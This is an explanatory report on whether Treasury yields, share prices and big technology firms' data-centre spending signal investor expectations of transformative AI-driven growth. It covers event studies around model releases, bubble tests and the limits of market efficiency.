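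Björkegren's result for closed models is not independent confirmation, because both studies use many of the same releases. Besides comparing open and closed models, he split his sample by each model's test score, its distance from the best model, the change in forecasts and, for open models, the country of origin. With five splits, the chance that at least one would reach a p-value of 0.01 by luck is about 5%. The gap between open and closed models probably isn't just a result of trying several splits, but the evidence for it is weaker than its p-value suggests.

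### How much 30 dates can show

The windows in both studies overlap heavily, so there are far fewer independent events than releases. Thirty windows of 61 trading days add up to 1,830 days, but the period Andrews and Farboodi studied has only about 800, so the average trading day falls in more than two windows. In 2025, which has 16 of the 30 dates, the average is nearly four.

Both studies handle the overlap with a regression that assumes every release in a group has the same effect and that these effects add up. Releases vary too much for this to be exactly true. Five of the 30 dates fall between 30 January and 27 February 2025, so unrelated news that lowered yields that month could look like the effect of five releases.

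Random dates cluster less than real releases do, so the test with random dates does not fully account for this problem and probably overstates the evidence. The test with shifted yields preserves the clusters, and its p-values for the falls are mostly higher. But that test had to leave out releases after early July 2025, which also makes it less likely to detect a real effect.

With so few events, a single coincidence can affect the results. GPT-4 and Claude 1 came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed. Andrews and Farboodi found similar falls in yields when they dropped any one date, but the results were no longer statistically significant when they dropped certain groups of two or three. When they controlled for economic surprises, stock market volatility and the tone of the news, yields still fell around releases with earlier forecasts, and the falls remained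 statistically significant for longer-term bonds.

It is also odd that shares in Nvidia, whose chips several AI companies use, behaved much as they did around random dates. One might expect news important enough to move the whole Treasury market to move Nvidia's shares too, although higher expected profits and a change in how investors value future money could offset each other.

The study's findings have changed between versions. The first version, *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi 2025), used 15 AI release dates from 2023 and 2024, including some by DeepSeek. Andrews and Farboodi expected unusually large moves in yields, some up and some down. Instead, the moves were ordinary in size but mostly downward, and yields on many bonds fell by almost 12 basis points on average. The p-value for ten-year Treasuries over 15 days was 0.03.

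In the September 2025 version, Andrews and Farboodi switched from averages to medians and slightly changed the list of releases, and that p-value rose to 0.15. The p-value for 30-year bonds rose only from 0.02 to 0.04. The first version estimated that the yearly chance of an extreme outcome fell by 0.21 percentage points per release, about twice the latest estimate, though it based the calculation on different bonds.

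Andrews and Farboodi tested the pattern on new data from the 2025 releases, and yields again fell around those that brought forecasts forward. So yields probably did fall around major closed releases, but the evidence that AI caused this is much weaker.

### The rise in yields since 2022

If each of the 30 releases had permanently lowered yields by 10 basis points, together they would have lowered yields by 3 percentage points. Instead, the 30-year real yield rose from 1.6% at the end of 2022 to 2.75% in March 2026, according to the figures that Chow and colleagues and Halperin cited. Ten-year Treasury yields rose over the following months and by October were at their highest in more than two decades, according to The Straits Times' *Bond market's big short bet gets wake-up call as AI trade wobbles*.

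EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) gives the latest real yield, for 2 December, and its change over the year. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the others.

| Yield | Early December 2025 | Early December 2026 | Change, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-year Treasury | 3.52% | 4.86% | +1.34 |
| Ten-year Treasury | 4.11% | 5.07% | +0.96 |
| Ten-year real yield | 1.85% | 2.91% | +1.06 |
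| Gap between ten-year nominal and real yields | 2.26% | 2.16% | −0.10 |
| Average rate implied for years 3 to 10 | 4.26% | 5.12% | +0.86 |

The fourth row roughly measures the inflation investors expect over ten years. It hardly changed, even though high oil prices during the war with Iran had added to inflation. The rise in long-term yields was therefore a rise in real interest rates.

### Four explanations for higher real rates

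**Inflation and the Federal Reserve.** High inflation can raise real yields if investors expect the Federal Reserve to fight it with higher interest rates. Two-year yields, which depend heavily on the Fed's next few decisions, rose the most. EconoTimes reported that by early December traders saw no chance that the Fed would leave its rate unchanged that month. This explanation fits the first two years well, but it is less convincing for years 3 to 10 unless investors expect the Fed to keep its rate high for most of the decade.

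The economist Robin Brooks thinks government deficits explain the rise in long-term yields. A government that borrows heavily may have to offer higher yields to find enough lenders, especially if they worry that they won't be repaid in full. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain*, Brooks (2026) points out that government borrowing is high by past standards, while net borrowing by companies is far below its level in the technology boom of the early 2000s.

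Lenders' worries about government debt should appear in the term premium. Economists can't observe this premium directly, so they estimate it by subtracting forecasts of short-term interest rates from long-term yields. The premium for years 3 to 10 is about 1.1 percentage points if investors expect short rates to average 4% over those years, and about 1.6 points if they expect 3.5%.

Estimates of the term premium depend on how a model forecasts short-term interest rates. This is a particular problem when asking whether AI has raised expected growth, because a model that assumes short rates will return to their past average will count a lasting rise in expected rates as a higher term premium. A high term premium estimate is therefore weak evidence that deficits, rather than growth, have raised yields.

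**Borrowing for data centres.** Companies with good credit ratings, led by large technology firms, had sold about $1.7 trillion of bonds in 2026 by mid-October, 29% more than by the same time in 2025. These bonds compete with Treasuries for lenders. Brooks's comparison with the early 2000s shows that companies are not the largest cause of heavy borrowing, but their bond sales could still be raising yields while the government also needs to borrow more.

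**Expected productivity growth.** Real yields rose, as they should if investors expected AI to speed up economic growth. If γ is 1 and growth expectations explain the whole rise, investors have raised their forecast of annual growth over the next decade by about one percentage point. That would be a big change in ordinary times, but it is tiny compared with growth of 30%. A coming transformation should also raise rates for later years more than for the next two, but the rate for years 3 to 10 rose less than the two-year yield.

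PIMCO argues that AI may even lower real rates and the term premium in the medium term by increasing demand for safe assets. Its evidence includes the fall in yields around model releases. If PIMCO is right, other forces must have outweighed AI's effect in 2026.

The AI boom has supported the economy through spending on data centres and added to inflation through demand for chips. Both effects make the Fed more likely to raise rates, so the boom may have caused part of the rise in two-year yields.

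### When AI shares fell

Two sudden falls in AI shares in autumn 2026 offer a way to compare these explanations. If AI had been pushing yields up, bad news for AI companies should have lowered yields.

During one week in mid-October, the Nasdaq 100 index of large, mostly technology companies fell by 5.5%, and ten-year Treasury yields fell by about 17 basis points. Investors were worried about slower revenue growth at Anthropic and the falling price of debt issued by CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI. AI shares fell again in early November, after the US midterm elections, as investors worried about tighter rules and permits for data centres. This time Brooks found almost no effect on yields.

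| Explanation for high yields | Expected effect of a fall in AI shares | October | November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation and the Fed | Lower yields if rate rises become less likely | Fits | Fits |
| Government deficits | Little change | Does not fit | Fits |
| Borrowing for data centres | Lower yields, especially on long bonds | Fits | Does not fit |
| Expected growth from AI | Lower yields, especially for distant years | Fits | Does not fit |

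The October fall in yields is weaker evidence against the deficit explanation than it appears from the table. Investors often buy Treasuries when shares drop, whatever had made yields high. Many funds had also bet on lower bond prices, and some had to buy bonds to close those bets, which pushed yields down further. The Straits Times reports that yields and the Nasdaq 100 had not both fallen by as much in a week since April 2025, and that for months before October Treasuries had mostly failed to protect investors when shares fell.

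Expectations about the Fed also changed in October. High inflation figures early in the week led traders to put the chance of a rate rise that month at about 50%, but the odds dropped as shares fell. Investors may have thought that a weaker AI boom would slow the economy and reduce inflation. They could have thought this without expecting AI to transform the economy.

Brooks relies mainly on the rate that investors set now for a ten-year loan starting in ten years, which near-term Fed decisions should hardly affect. That rate did not fall in the November week, although one would expect at least a small drop if borrowing for data centres or hopes for AI had been keeping distant rates high.

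Brooks also cites a strong jobs report from the end of the same week. Employers had added 165,000 jobs, compared with a forecast of 70,000, and two-year yields rose by 5 basis points. He considers this a bigger rise than one would expect so soon after the fall in AI shares if US growth depended heavily on AI. But the rise was mostly a reaction to the jobs figures, which may have hidden any effect of the share falls on short-term yields. The election may also have changed what investors expected about taxes and spending, which would affect long-term yields for reasons unrelated to AI.

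Shares and yields also moved together when technology shares recovered. In the week to early December, the broader Nasdaq index rose by 5% and the ten-year real yield rose by 0.18 points, roughly the reverse of October. Both weeks are hard to reconcile with the pattern around model releases, in which good news about AI seemed to lower yields. News about revenue and debt may affect bonds differently from news about what AI can do. The December week also does not look like growing belief in a distant transformation, since two-year Treasury yields rose more than ten-year yields, by 0.17 points compared with 0.13.

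## What share prices and AI investment imply

Shareholders, unlike bondholders, earn more if AI makes companies more profitable, so share prices should reflect hopes for AI more directly than bond yields do. The amount that companies spend on building data centres also indicates what they expect from AI. Both suggest considerable optimism, but turning either into a forecast for the whole economy requires several doubtful assumptions.

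### What a share price combines

Wang and Chen's *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026) gives four reasons a share price can be high. Investors may expect large profits, accept a low return, value the firm's chance to expand later, or hope to resell the share for more. A low required return or hopes of resale can raise prices even if nobody expects faster growth.

AI firms can also gain while the economy does not. If a search company uses AI to take $10 billion of advertising revenue from newspapers, its shareholders benefit but total output hardly changes. A chip maker with few rivals can charge high prices, taking profits its customers would otherwise have kept. Conversely, if many firms sell equally good AI at cost, customers get most of the benefit, and AI shares can do badly in a booming economy.

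Nvidia's revenue from data centres was $75.2 billion in the first quarter of its 2027 financial year, according to Wang and Chen, and $89 billion in the second, according to Fortune's *Nvidia doubled its quarterly revenue to $96 billion and crushes estimates* (2026). These sales show that other companies are spending heavily on AI, but not that the spending has paid off.

### Growth implied by the S&P 500

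The simplest way to get a growth forecast from share prices is the Gordon formula, which assumes that dividends grow at a constant rate forever:

dividend yield = required return − growth

Wachter and Wachter apply it to the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, whose dividend yield was 1.06% in May 2026. They estimate the required return by adding a 30-year TIPS yield of 2.7% to an assumed equity premium of 5%, and round the total to 8%. This implies dividend growth of about 7% a year after inflation.

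The implied dividend growth rate changes one for one with the required return, so a return of 7% implies growth of 5.9% and a return of 9% implies 7.9%. If investors expect dividends to grow by only 2%, the same prices imply a required return of 3.1%, barely above the TIPS yield. Prices are even more sensitive to the required return. With growth fixed at 6.94%, raising the required return from 8% to 9% would cut the index from 94 to 49 times its dividends.

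The dividend yield also leaves out share buybacks. If companies spend another 1.5% of the index's value on buybacks each year, total payouts would need to grow by 5.4%. Dividends can grow faster than the economy for decades, though not forever, so high share prices are only weak evidence that investors expect economic growth to speed up.

### The investment boom

Investment is a more direct measure of what AI companies expect. Wachter and Wachter add up capital expenditure at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle.

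| Year | Capital expenditure, $ billion | Compared with US GDP | Compared with US private fixed investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 155 | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| 2024 | 226 | 0.8% | 4.3% |
| 2025 | 381 | 1.2% | 7.1% |
| 2026, forecast | 755 | 2.4% | 13.7% |
| 2027, estimate | 1,090 | 3.4% | 19.2% |

The 2026 total comes mostly from the companies' own forecasts from early 2026. No company had published a forecast for 2027, so Wachter and Wachter estimated that year's total from signed contracts, leases and recent growth.

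Two of the companies have since raised their plans for 2026. Amazon now expects to spend about $220 billion, up from $200 billion, according to Fortune's *Andy Jassy said Amazon will spend $220 billion this year* (July 2026). Alphabet raised its range from $175–185 billion to $195–205 billion, according to SiliconANGLE's *Alphabet's stock sinks after it bumps up AI infrastructure spending yet again*, published the same month. With the other three forecasts unchanged, the total for 2026 is about $795 billion.

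These sums overstate the direct boost to US output, because the companies also build abroad and import much of their equipment. If a firm spends $100 billion on servers and $70 billion goes to foreign factories, US GDP rises by at most $30 billion. In *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) report that US investment in computers and related equipment grew at an annual rate of 104% in early 2025, but that its effect on GDP growth was much smaller after subtracting imports. They expect sales of computing from the new data centres to add about as much to GDP as the investment has, provided that prices do not fall much and the data centres remain heavily used.

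### From investment to productivity

Wachter and Wachter assume that firms invest only what they expect to earn back. In their model, a firm adds capital until the last dollar earns 40 cents a year. Investors require 15 cents of that as a return, and the other 25 cents covers wear and obsolescence. If the AI sector becomes twice as productive, firms want twice as much capital.

The five companies' spending in 2022 serves as the starting point. If $155 billion was just enough to replace the quarter of their capital that wore out, they owned $620 billion of it. From 2024 to 2027 they spend a total of $2,452 billion. Suppose productivity has risen *m*-fold. In the first year, the firms replace a quarter of their old capital and expand the total to *m* times its former size. In each of the next three years, they replace a quarter of the larger total. So

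620 × [0.25 + (*m* − 1) + 3 × 0.25*m*] = 2,452

and *m* is 2.69. By this calculation, the companies are investing as if AI-sector productivity had risen about 2.7-fold.

Wachter and Wachter's measure of productivity differs from total factor productivity. A 2.7-fold rise in their measure increases AI output 1.9-fold if capital stays the same, and 2.7-fold once capital has also grown 2.7-fold.

The estimate is fairly sensitive to its inputs. If spending in 2027 only matched the original forecast for 2026, *m* would be 2.4. If capital lost 15% of its value a year instead of 25%, because data-centre buildings outlast chips, *m* would be 2.2. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter moved the expansion towards the end of the period, when most of the spending happens, and *m* rose to between 3.4 and 5.

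The profits this spending requires are easier to compare with company accounts. Capital of about $1.67 trillion (2.69 × $620 billion) has to earn about $670 billion a year before depreciation. Microsoft accounts for roughly $100 billion a year of the increase since 2022. In early 2026, its AI business had annualized revenue of $37 billion before costs, though that was up 123% from a year earlier.

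### Three scenarios for 2030

To project output, Wachter and Wachter allow for two more jumps in AI productivity, each as large as the first. One could come in 2029 and one in 2030, each with a 50% chance. They call the outcome with both jumps "singularity", although output stays finite. The last column below shows the added output as a compound annual rate over seven years.

| Scenario | Probability | AI productivity compared with before the boom | AI's share of output | Added output | Added growth, points a year |
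|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate, no more jumps | 25% | 2.7 times | 8.0% | 5.4% | 0.8 |
| Transformative, one more | 50% | 7.2 times | 19.0% | 19.7% | 2.6 |
| Singularity, two more | 25% | 19.5 times | 38.7% | 58.2% | 6.8 |

The paper's abstract gives the added output in the top scenario as 58%, but its introduction gives about 40%. The tables support 58%. In the model, output outside AI stays constant. It made up 96.9% of the old economy and makes up 61.3% of the new one in the top scenario, so total output must be 0.969/0.613, or 1.58, times its original level. The 40% may be AI's share of output, given by mistake.

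Only the moderate scenario comes from the investment data. Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% chances because a yes-or-no event is most uncertain at 50%, and they had no separate evidence on how large later jumps would be. They expect firms to close only a third of the gap between actual and desired capital each year, so the full 58% would arrive after 2030.

Even the top scenario is far from explosive growth. It amounts to roughly 9% a year, including the ordinary growth of about 2.5% a year that Wachter and Wachter assume. In each scenario, more than a fifth of the added output would go on replacing worn-out AI equipment. GDP counts these replacements as output, but they leave nobody better off.

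Wachter and Wachter describe the moderate scenario as an order of magnitude above estimates like Acemoglu's. That comparison exaggerates the difference. Acemoglu's figure of less than 1% over a decade is for total factor productivity, while the scenario's 5.4% also includes output from extra capital. Excluding that output, the gain is about 2.9%.

The moderate scenario would also hurt the companies that supply the AI boom. AI investment would fall to $441 billion a year, about 60% below the estimate for 2027, even though the earlier spending had earned its required return. A collapse in chip orders would therefore not prove that the technology had failed.

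Wachter and Wachter assume a 4% chance of another jump each year after 2030. They chose this figure to make the AI sector grow by about 7% a year on average, the rate they calculated for dividend growth. But those dividends come from all S&P 500 companies, and AI was only about 3% of output before the boom, so the two growth rates are only roughly comparable. In the moderate scenario, AI adds an average of 30% to output by 2050, although 44% of the simulated histories have no further jumps.

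### A small rise in the safe rate

Wachter and Wachter predict that AI will raise the safe real interest rate by about half a percentage point and the equity premium by about three. The figures below assume a risk aversion of 3.

| Case | Safe rate | Equity premium |
|---|---|---|
| No AI boom | 3.63% | 0.39% |
| AI keeps its share from the moderate scenario | 3.81% | 0.42% |
| AI keeps its share from the singularity scenario | 4.18% | 1.00% |
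| AI makes up almost the whole economy | 4.16% | 3.53% |

The three-point rise in the premium therefore applies only if AI takes over almost the whole economy. The model also starts with a premium of 0.39%, far below the 5% that Wachter and Wachter use in the Gordon formula. The model's premium is for a claim to all consumption, which is less risky than shares, but the difference is large enough to make the predicted rise unreliable. If the premium on shares rose from 5% to 8%, the dividend yield from May would imply growth of nearly 10% rather than 7%.

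The safe rate rises only a little in this model, even though long-run growth averages about 7% a year once AI dominates the economy. That growth comes in rare jumps. In 96 years out of 100 there is no jump, and a bond is as useful to its owner as before. Shares pay most after a jump, when people are already rich and value extra money less, so investors demand a higher average return on them. If growth does come this way, moderate bond yields are compatible with much more optimism than the simple interest-rate formula suggests.

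### Overbuilding and races

Managers may be wrong about what their investment will earn. Wachter and Wachter mention the fibre-optic networks of the late 1990s, which cost far more than later demand justified. In such a case, the calculation accurately measures what managers believed but is a poor guide to productivity.

Companies in a race could overbuild even if every manager judged the technology correctly. Wachter and Wachter cite 1980 work by Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showing that firms competing for a winner-take-all prize can together invest too much. If the five companies' planned market shares added up to 150%, the market would justify only two thirds of the capital they are building. In that case, *m* would drop from 2.7 to 1.8, and the added output in the moderate scenario would fall from 5.4% to about 2.5%.

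Companies may also invest in AI to protect their existing profits. A firm that fears losing $60 billion of profit to a rival's AI can sensibly spend $50 billion to keep it, even if customers spend no more in total. Such investment meets Wachter and Wachter's condition that firms expect to earn their money back, but it does not imply that output will increase.

They reply by repeating the calculation for each company as if it expected to be the only survivor. The implied rise in productivity is still 2-fold for Amazon, 3.1-fold for Alphabet and 6.1-fold for Oracle. This doesn't solve the problem, because a company that hopes to take its rivals' customers will invest heavily no matter how productive AI is. Oracle, which spent only $5 billion in 2022, probably expects to gain market share.

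Some of the errors make the investment totals too low rather than too high. The totals leave out smaller builders such as CoreWeave, and cautious managers might invest too little. Still, overbuilding seems the greater risk while several companies are spending this much to serve the same customers.

Overbuilding may not show up in reported profits for a while. Microsoft, Alphabet, Meta and Amazon all lengthened the assumed life of their servers between 2022 and 2025, which cut their combined yearly depreciation by more than $10 billion. Spreading the cost of $600 billion of servers over six years instead of four would raise yearly profits by $50 billion without bringing in any more cash. In 2025, Amazon shortened the assumed life of some equipment, citing the pace of AI development.

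### Railways and telecoms

US telecoms investment peaked at about 1.5% of GDP in the late 1990s. AI investment was just below that level in 2025 and is far above it in 2026.

Railways are a closer match in size. If British railway capital earned 5% a year between 1850 and 1870, Crafts's figures imply that it was worth 42% of GDP and that expanding it took about 2.5% of GDP a year. The productivity gains he attributed to railways add up to roughly 5% over the two decades. Wachter and Wachter's moderate scenario reaches a similar gain in about a third of the time.

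Investors in new technologies often did worse than the economy as a whole. British railway shares dropped sharply after the boom of the 1840s, and telecoms and internet shares collapsed after 2000, as Sarkar and Wells (2026) recount in *Is There an AI Bubble?* Yet computing and communications made their largest contribution to American growth in the late 1990s. A crash in AI shares would therefore be poor evidence that AI had no economic value.

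Wachter and Wachter consider US railways the closest precedent. The network grew from 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and most of it closed only decades later, after cars and motorways had taken its traffic. They point out that income per person rose 2.8-fold between 1850 and 1910. But that is 1.7% a year, the same as Roodman's average for the United States since 1820. Railways may have helped sustain growth, but there is no sign that they raised it above its usual rate.

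Overinvestment in AI would also leave behind less useful infrastructure than overinvestment in railways or fibre. Unused track or fibre can still carry traffic ten years later, but Wachter and Wachter expect today's chips to need replacing in about four years. They cite an estimate that computing equipment makes up two thirds of the cost of an AI data centre, with buildings and power supply making up the rest.

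### How rational prices can rise and crash

Share prices can soar and then collapse during a technological revolution even if investors make no mistakes, as Ľuboš Pástor and Pietro Veronesi explained in *Technological Revolutions and Stock Prices* (2009). Nobody knows at first how productive a new technology will be, and this uncertainty can raise prices because a share can gain much more from good news than it can lose from bad.

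The Gordon formula shows how much uncertainty about growth can raise a share's value. Suppose investors require a return of 8% and think a firm's dividends are equally likely to grow by 1% or 7% a year. The share is worth 14 times its dividend at 1% growth and 100 times at 7%, so the average is 57. If investors were sure of 4% growth, it would be worth 25 times its dividend.

While the technology is used on a small scale, its failure would hurt few people, and investors who own many other shares can mostly ignore the risk. As it spreads, failure would damage the whole economy, so investors demand a higher return. If the required return in the example rises to 9%, the price drops from 57 to 31 times the dividend, a loss of 45%, even though investors are no less optimistic about growth.

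AI investment has risen from 3% to about 14% of US private investment in four years, so AI has become a risk for the whole economy. Pástor and Veronesi's account therefore implies that large falls in share prices are likely at some point, but not that they can be predicted. They argued that such "bubbles" can be seen only afterwards.

### Testing for a bubble

Economists usually define a bubble as the part of a price that expected profits cannot justify. Because nobody can observe expected profits, the most common tests look for explosive prices instead. They fit an equation such as

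*x*ₜ = μ + δ*x*ₜ₋₁ + noise

where *x* is the price or its logarithm. The price wanders at random if δ is 1, and gains build on themselves if δ is above 1.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) showed in *Technology Fundamentals and False Bubble Detection* that a test for share-price bubbles can give a false alarm when a real technology temporarily raises dividend growth. They simulated share prices with such a rise and no bubble. A test designed to give false alarms 5% of the time gave them in at least 93% of the simulations.

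They then estimated how the Nasdaq usually moves with productivity, patents and investment in information technology, and tested only the part of the index that these factors could not explain. That part still showed explosive pricing between December 1999 and March 2000, but not between 2020 and 2025, when the index was on average about 17% below the level their equation predicted.

This is weaker evidence against an AI bubble than it seems. If excited investors pay for too many data centres, the extra investment raises the level that the equation treats as justified. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and do not claim to have ruled out a bubble. Their adjusted test detects the dot-com boom only at the 10% significance level and misses it in several variations, so it could easily miss a smaller bubble.

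Sarkar and Wells, who allowed for changes in price volatility, found no explosive pricing in the Nasdaq for 2020–2026 but did find it in individual companies. Episodes that began in autumn 2025 at Alphabet and the chip makers TSMC and Micron were still under way when their data ended. Chen and colleagues disagree about Alphabet, because they could explain its share price rise by its revenue and research spending.

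An explosive share price may be a poor guide to later returns, as Nvidia shows. Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's explosive period from November 2023 to September 2024, but its shares reached $147 in November 2024, and the company was worth about $4.5 trillion by March 2026. Anyone who sold when the test first detected explosive growth would have missed most of that gain. Wang and Chen cite a 2019 study of industries that similarly found that sharp price rises made a crash more likely but did not reliably lead to low average returns.

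Both sets of tests use data from before AI shares fell in autumn 2026, and they cover only publicly traded companies. Wang and Chen think bubbles are more likely among private AI developers, software firms with thin profits and speculative data-centre projects, which have no daily prices to test.

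## Whether markets can price an event without precedent

Low bond yields are evidence against explosive growth only if investors who expected such growth would have pushed yields up. Many economists assume they would, because anyone who spots a wrong price can profit by trading until it is right. This reasoning underlies the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices reflect the available information, so nobody can use that information to earn extra returns.

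### The case for trusting prices

Chow and colleagues estimated the money at stake by starting from about $17 trillion of privately held US Treasury bonds, whose value would drop by about 4% for each percentage point that interest rates rose. If rates rose by three points, bondholders would lose about $2 trillion. No single trader could win all of that, because someone who bets against $10 million of bonds gains only on those $10 million.

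Traders have sometimes priced in facts that the public did not know. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, investors seem to have worked out which company was responsible before any official finding. In 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen 461% after hydrogen bomb tests, while shares in producers of other candidate metals had stayed flat. He correctly inferred that the bomb used lithium. His employer, the research organisation RAND, suppressed his paper.

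Basil Halperin, who co-wrote the bond-market argument, gave another example in September 2025 on the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *What Markets Tell Us About AI Timelines (with Basil Halperin)*. Researchers studied about 20 coups organised by the CIA and found that shares in companies that stood to benefit rose beforehand, apparently because of leaks. He also warned against reading too much into anecdotes like the one about lithium. In these cases somebody already knew the answer or could soon find it out, whereas nobody knows whether AI will bring explosive growth by 2045. Chow and colleagues listed tests of how well markets forecast over long periods as future work.

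People who bet against market prices usually do badly. Most professional fund managers earn less, after fees, than an index of the shares they choose from. Investors bet for many years that Japan's heavy government debt would push up its bond yields. Ten-year yields instead fell from just under 2% in 2000 to below zero in 2016, and traders came to call the bet the "widow-maker". This record should make any trader cautious, but it is weaker evidence that prices are right, because a trader can lose money for years on a forecast that proves correct.

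### What could keep a belief out of bond yields

Halperin told Benzell and Fradkin that asset prices are roughly an average of investors' beliefs, weighted by wealth and perhaps by willingness to take risks. Suppose investors with 2% of all wealth think 30-year bonds should yield 10% after inflation, and everyone else thinks 2.5%. The average would be 2.65%, too small a difference to distinguish from ordinary variation. If the first group held 30% of wealth, the average would be 4.75%, which would be obvious. A small group can have more influence than its wealth suggests only by borrowing to make large bets, which is difficult for several reasons.

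One reason markets might misprice an event without precedent is that the bet may take decades to pay. Halperin compares this to prediction markets, where candidates with no hope of becoming president can have surprisingly good odds years before an election. Suppose a contract pays $1 if such a candidate wins in four years, and someone sells it for 10 cents. She has to set aside the other 90 cents until the election, so she earns 2.7% a year if the candidate loses. If a bank pays 4%, she won't bother, and the price can stay at 10 cents even if everyone knows the candidate will lose.

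In that market, a long wait can keep prices from reflecting a belief even if everyone shares it. Bond owners, however, can simply sell. If most owners of 30-year Treasuries came to expect explosive growth by 2045, they could sell the bonds they thought overpriced without waiting until 2045 or putting up any money. The wait discourages only people who don't own bonds and would have to borrow them to bet against them, so it keeps the belief out of bond prices only while few people hold it.

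Winnings may also arrive too late to be useful. Suppose a security pays $100 the day after AI either kills everyone or makes them so rich that money hardly matters. Its owner would have little or no use for the $100, so nobody would pay much for it beforehand. Betting against bonds has the same weakness if other investors change their minds about AI too late for the profits to be useful.

If millions of people expected rapid economic change from AI, they would save less, which would raise yields even without any such bets. A few rich believers could not do this alone. People worldwide save roughly $30 trillion a year, so if a hundred billionaires each spent an extra $1 billion a year, total saving would fall by a third of 1%.

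Holding the bet is expensive too. One reader of the 2023 post found that borrowing shares of a long inflation-protected bond fund to bet against it cost between 4% and 6.4% a year. At 5% a year, nine years of fees would use up the 45% gain from a three-point rise in real rates. If yields fell in the meantime, lenders would demand more collateral and clients might withdraw their money.

Another reader pointed out that the trading firm Jane Street, where some of the staff follow debates about AI, does not make multi-year bets on interest rates. An employee who wanted to make one would have to leave and raise hundreds of millions of dollars from backers. Early traders might also run out of people to persuade. If only 3% of investors are open to the idea and all of them have already bet, yields stop rising and the bet only costs money. But bond owners who sell pay none of these fees, so a belief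 that most of them held would still affect yields, however high the costs of betting.

Most investors may not have studied the question. Halperin thought very few people in finance were considering transformative AI in early 2023. By September 2025 the idea had spread, but the average ten-year growth forecast at banks and consultancies had hardly changed. A belief that few people have examined can't be widely held, so this obstacle too can keep only a minority view out of prices. A low yield may therefore mean that most investors have no opinion on AI and growth, rather than that they have considered explosive growth and rejected it.

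Finally, some buyers hold bonds for reasons unrelated to growth. A pension fund that owes payments in 2050 can buy bonds that mature in 2050 and ignore growth forecasts. Such buyers lower yields, but to hide a change in other investors' beliefs, they would have to buy whatever those investors sold. If the owners of a quarter of privately held Treasuries had wanted to sell in 2023, they would have had more than $4 trillion of bonds to sell, far more than pension funds would suddenly need.

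A central bank has no such limit, because it can create money to buy bonds. From 1942 to 1951, the Federal Reserve kept yields on long-term Treasuries at or below about 2.5%. Such a cap could keep yields low even if nearly everyone expected explosive growth, although people would probably spend more and inflation would rise. The Fed was clearly not capping yields like this when ten-year yields passed 5% in 2026.

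### July 1914 and February 2020

Wars and pandemics have happened before, so investors should find them easier to price than explosive growth. Yet the historian Niall Ferguson has argued that bond investors largely failed to see the First World War coming. Bond prices moved little between the assassination of Archduke Franz Ferdinand on 28 June 1914 and Austria-Hungary's ultimatum to Serbia on 23 July. Consols, British government bonds with no repayment date, then lost a little under a tenth of their value by the end of July. By 1920 they had lost more than a third, and inflation had made the real loss much larger.

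The surprise alone does not prove that investors had mispriced the bonds. If they had seen a 5% chance of a war that would cut the price of consols by a third, that risk should have lowered the price by less than 2%, which would be very hard to detect afterwards. The case is more useful as a warning to anyone planning to trade on a rare event. The London Stock Exchange closed on 31 July and stayed closed until January, so someone who had foreseen the war but waited for others to agree would have had about a week to sell.

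The delay was shorter in 2020. The S&P 500 rose by about 5% between the start of the year and 19 February, then fell by 34% by 23 March as Covid-19 spread. Commenters on the post by Chow and colleagues disagreed about whether investors should have reacted sooner. One recalled a worried post on the same forum on 26 January and friends stocking up on supplies by 6 February. Another replied that only one participant in a mid-January forecasting tournament had thought the virus was more likely than not to kill 10,000 people.

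A third reader found that 21 February was the first day on which at least three countries besides China each confirmed ten or more new cases. By that reader's account, investors were waiting for evidence that the virus was spreading abroad. The index was back at a record high by August, which makes it even harder to say what the right price was in February.

At worst, prices lagged about four weeks behind well-informed amateurs. A bet against shares would have paid off within two months, so neither a long wait nor years of fees can explain the lag. The most likely explanation is that few investors were convinced at first, and prices fell within days once many were. An AI forecast could remain a minority view for much longer, because AI has no equivalent of a daily case count to persuade everyone else.

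### Investors who bought chip makers early

Some people who expected rapid AI progress have made a lot of money. Halperin said on the Future of Life Institute podcast that Nvidia's shares had risen about 1,000% since the post appeared in January 2023. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose arguments with Halperin had inspired the post, had started an investment fund with about $1.5 billion and a reported return of 47%.

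These returns suggest that investors in early 2023 underestimated how capable AI would become and how many chips companies would buy as a result. They are much weaker evidence about economic growth. Nvidia's data-centre sales equal only about 1.1% of US GDP, and its customers can spend that much without any rise in growth. Investors who bought the shares expecting only better chatbots earned the same return as those who expected explosive growth.

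Their success also helps explain why believers have had little effect on bonds. Aschenbrenner expects interest rates to rise once bond traders catch on, according to Halperin. But anyone with limited money will put it where the return looks highest, and a bet against Treasuries can't return 1,000% without heavy borrowing.

Stories about successful investors come from a biased sample. If a thousand people each back one of ten fashionable technologies at random, and one technology takes off, about a hundred of them will look far-sighted. The other nine hundred rarely talk about their bets. Halperin bought shares in the chip maker TSMC when he was about 14, on his father's advice, but sold them during the financial crisis in the week the market hit bottom, so he missed the gains when TSMC became one of the great winners of the AI boom.

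A fairer test would start with everyone who publicly predicted rapid AI progress in, say, 2020, and measure the returns on all their investments. It would also adjust for risk, since investors in volatile shares can earn high returns without special knowledge.

### Whether doubters must reject efficient markets

The best-argued objection in the comments on the 2023 post was that prices only combine what traders think. The reader who made it believed that traders had not assigned any probability to transformative AI, so bond prices could not reflect one. Others replied that this hardly mattered, because traders who ignored AI would miss a chance to profit if it were coming soon, and people have a strong incentive to look for important probabilities they have missed. One reader went further and argued that denying traders had thought about AI meant rejecting the efficient market hypothesis,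 because AI progress is public information.

Chow and colleagues define the efficient market hypothesis as the claim that today's price is the best available guide to the future price, after allowing for risk. This is a more modest claim than that prices contain the best forecast of distant events. Suppose investors will ignore AI until 2034. AI then has no bearing on the best forecast of a bond's price in 2027, and a trader who knows AI matters can't profit from that knowledge for years. The market is efficient in the sense that nobody can easily beat it, even though its prices contain no information about AI.

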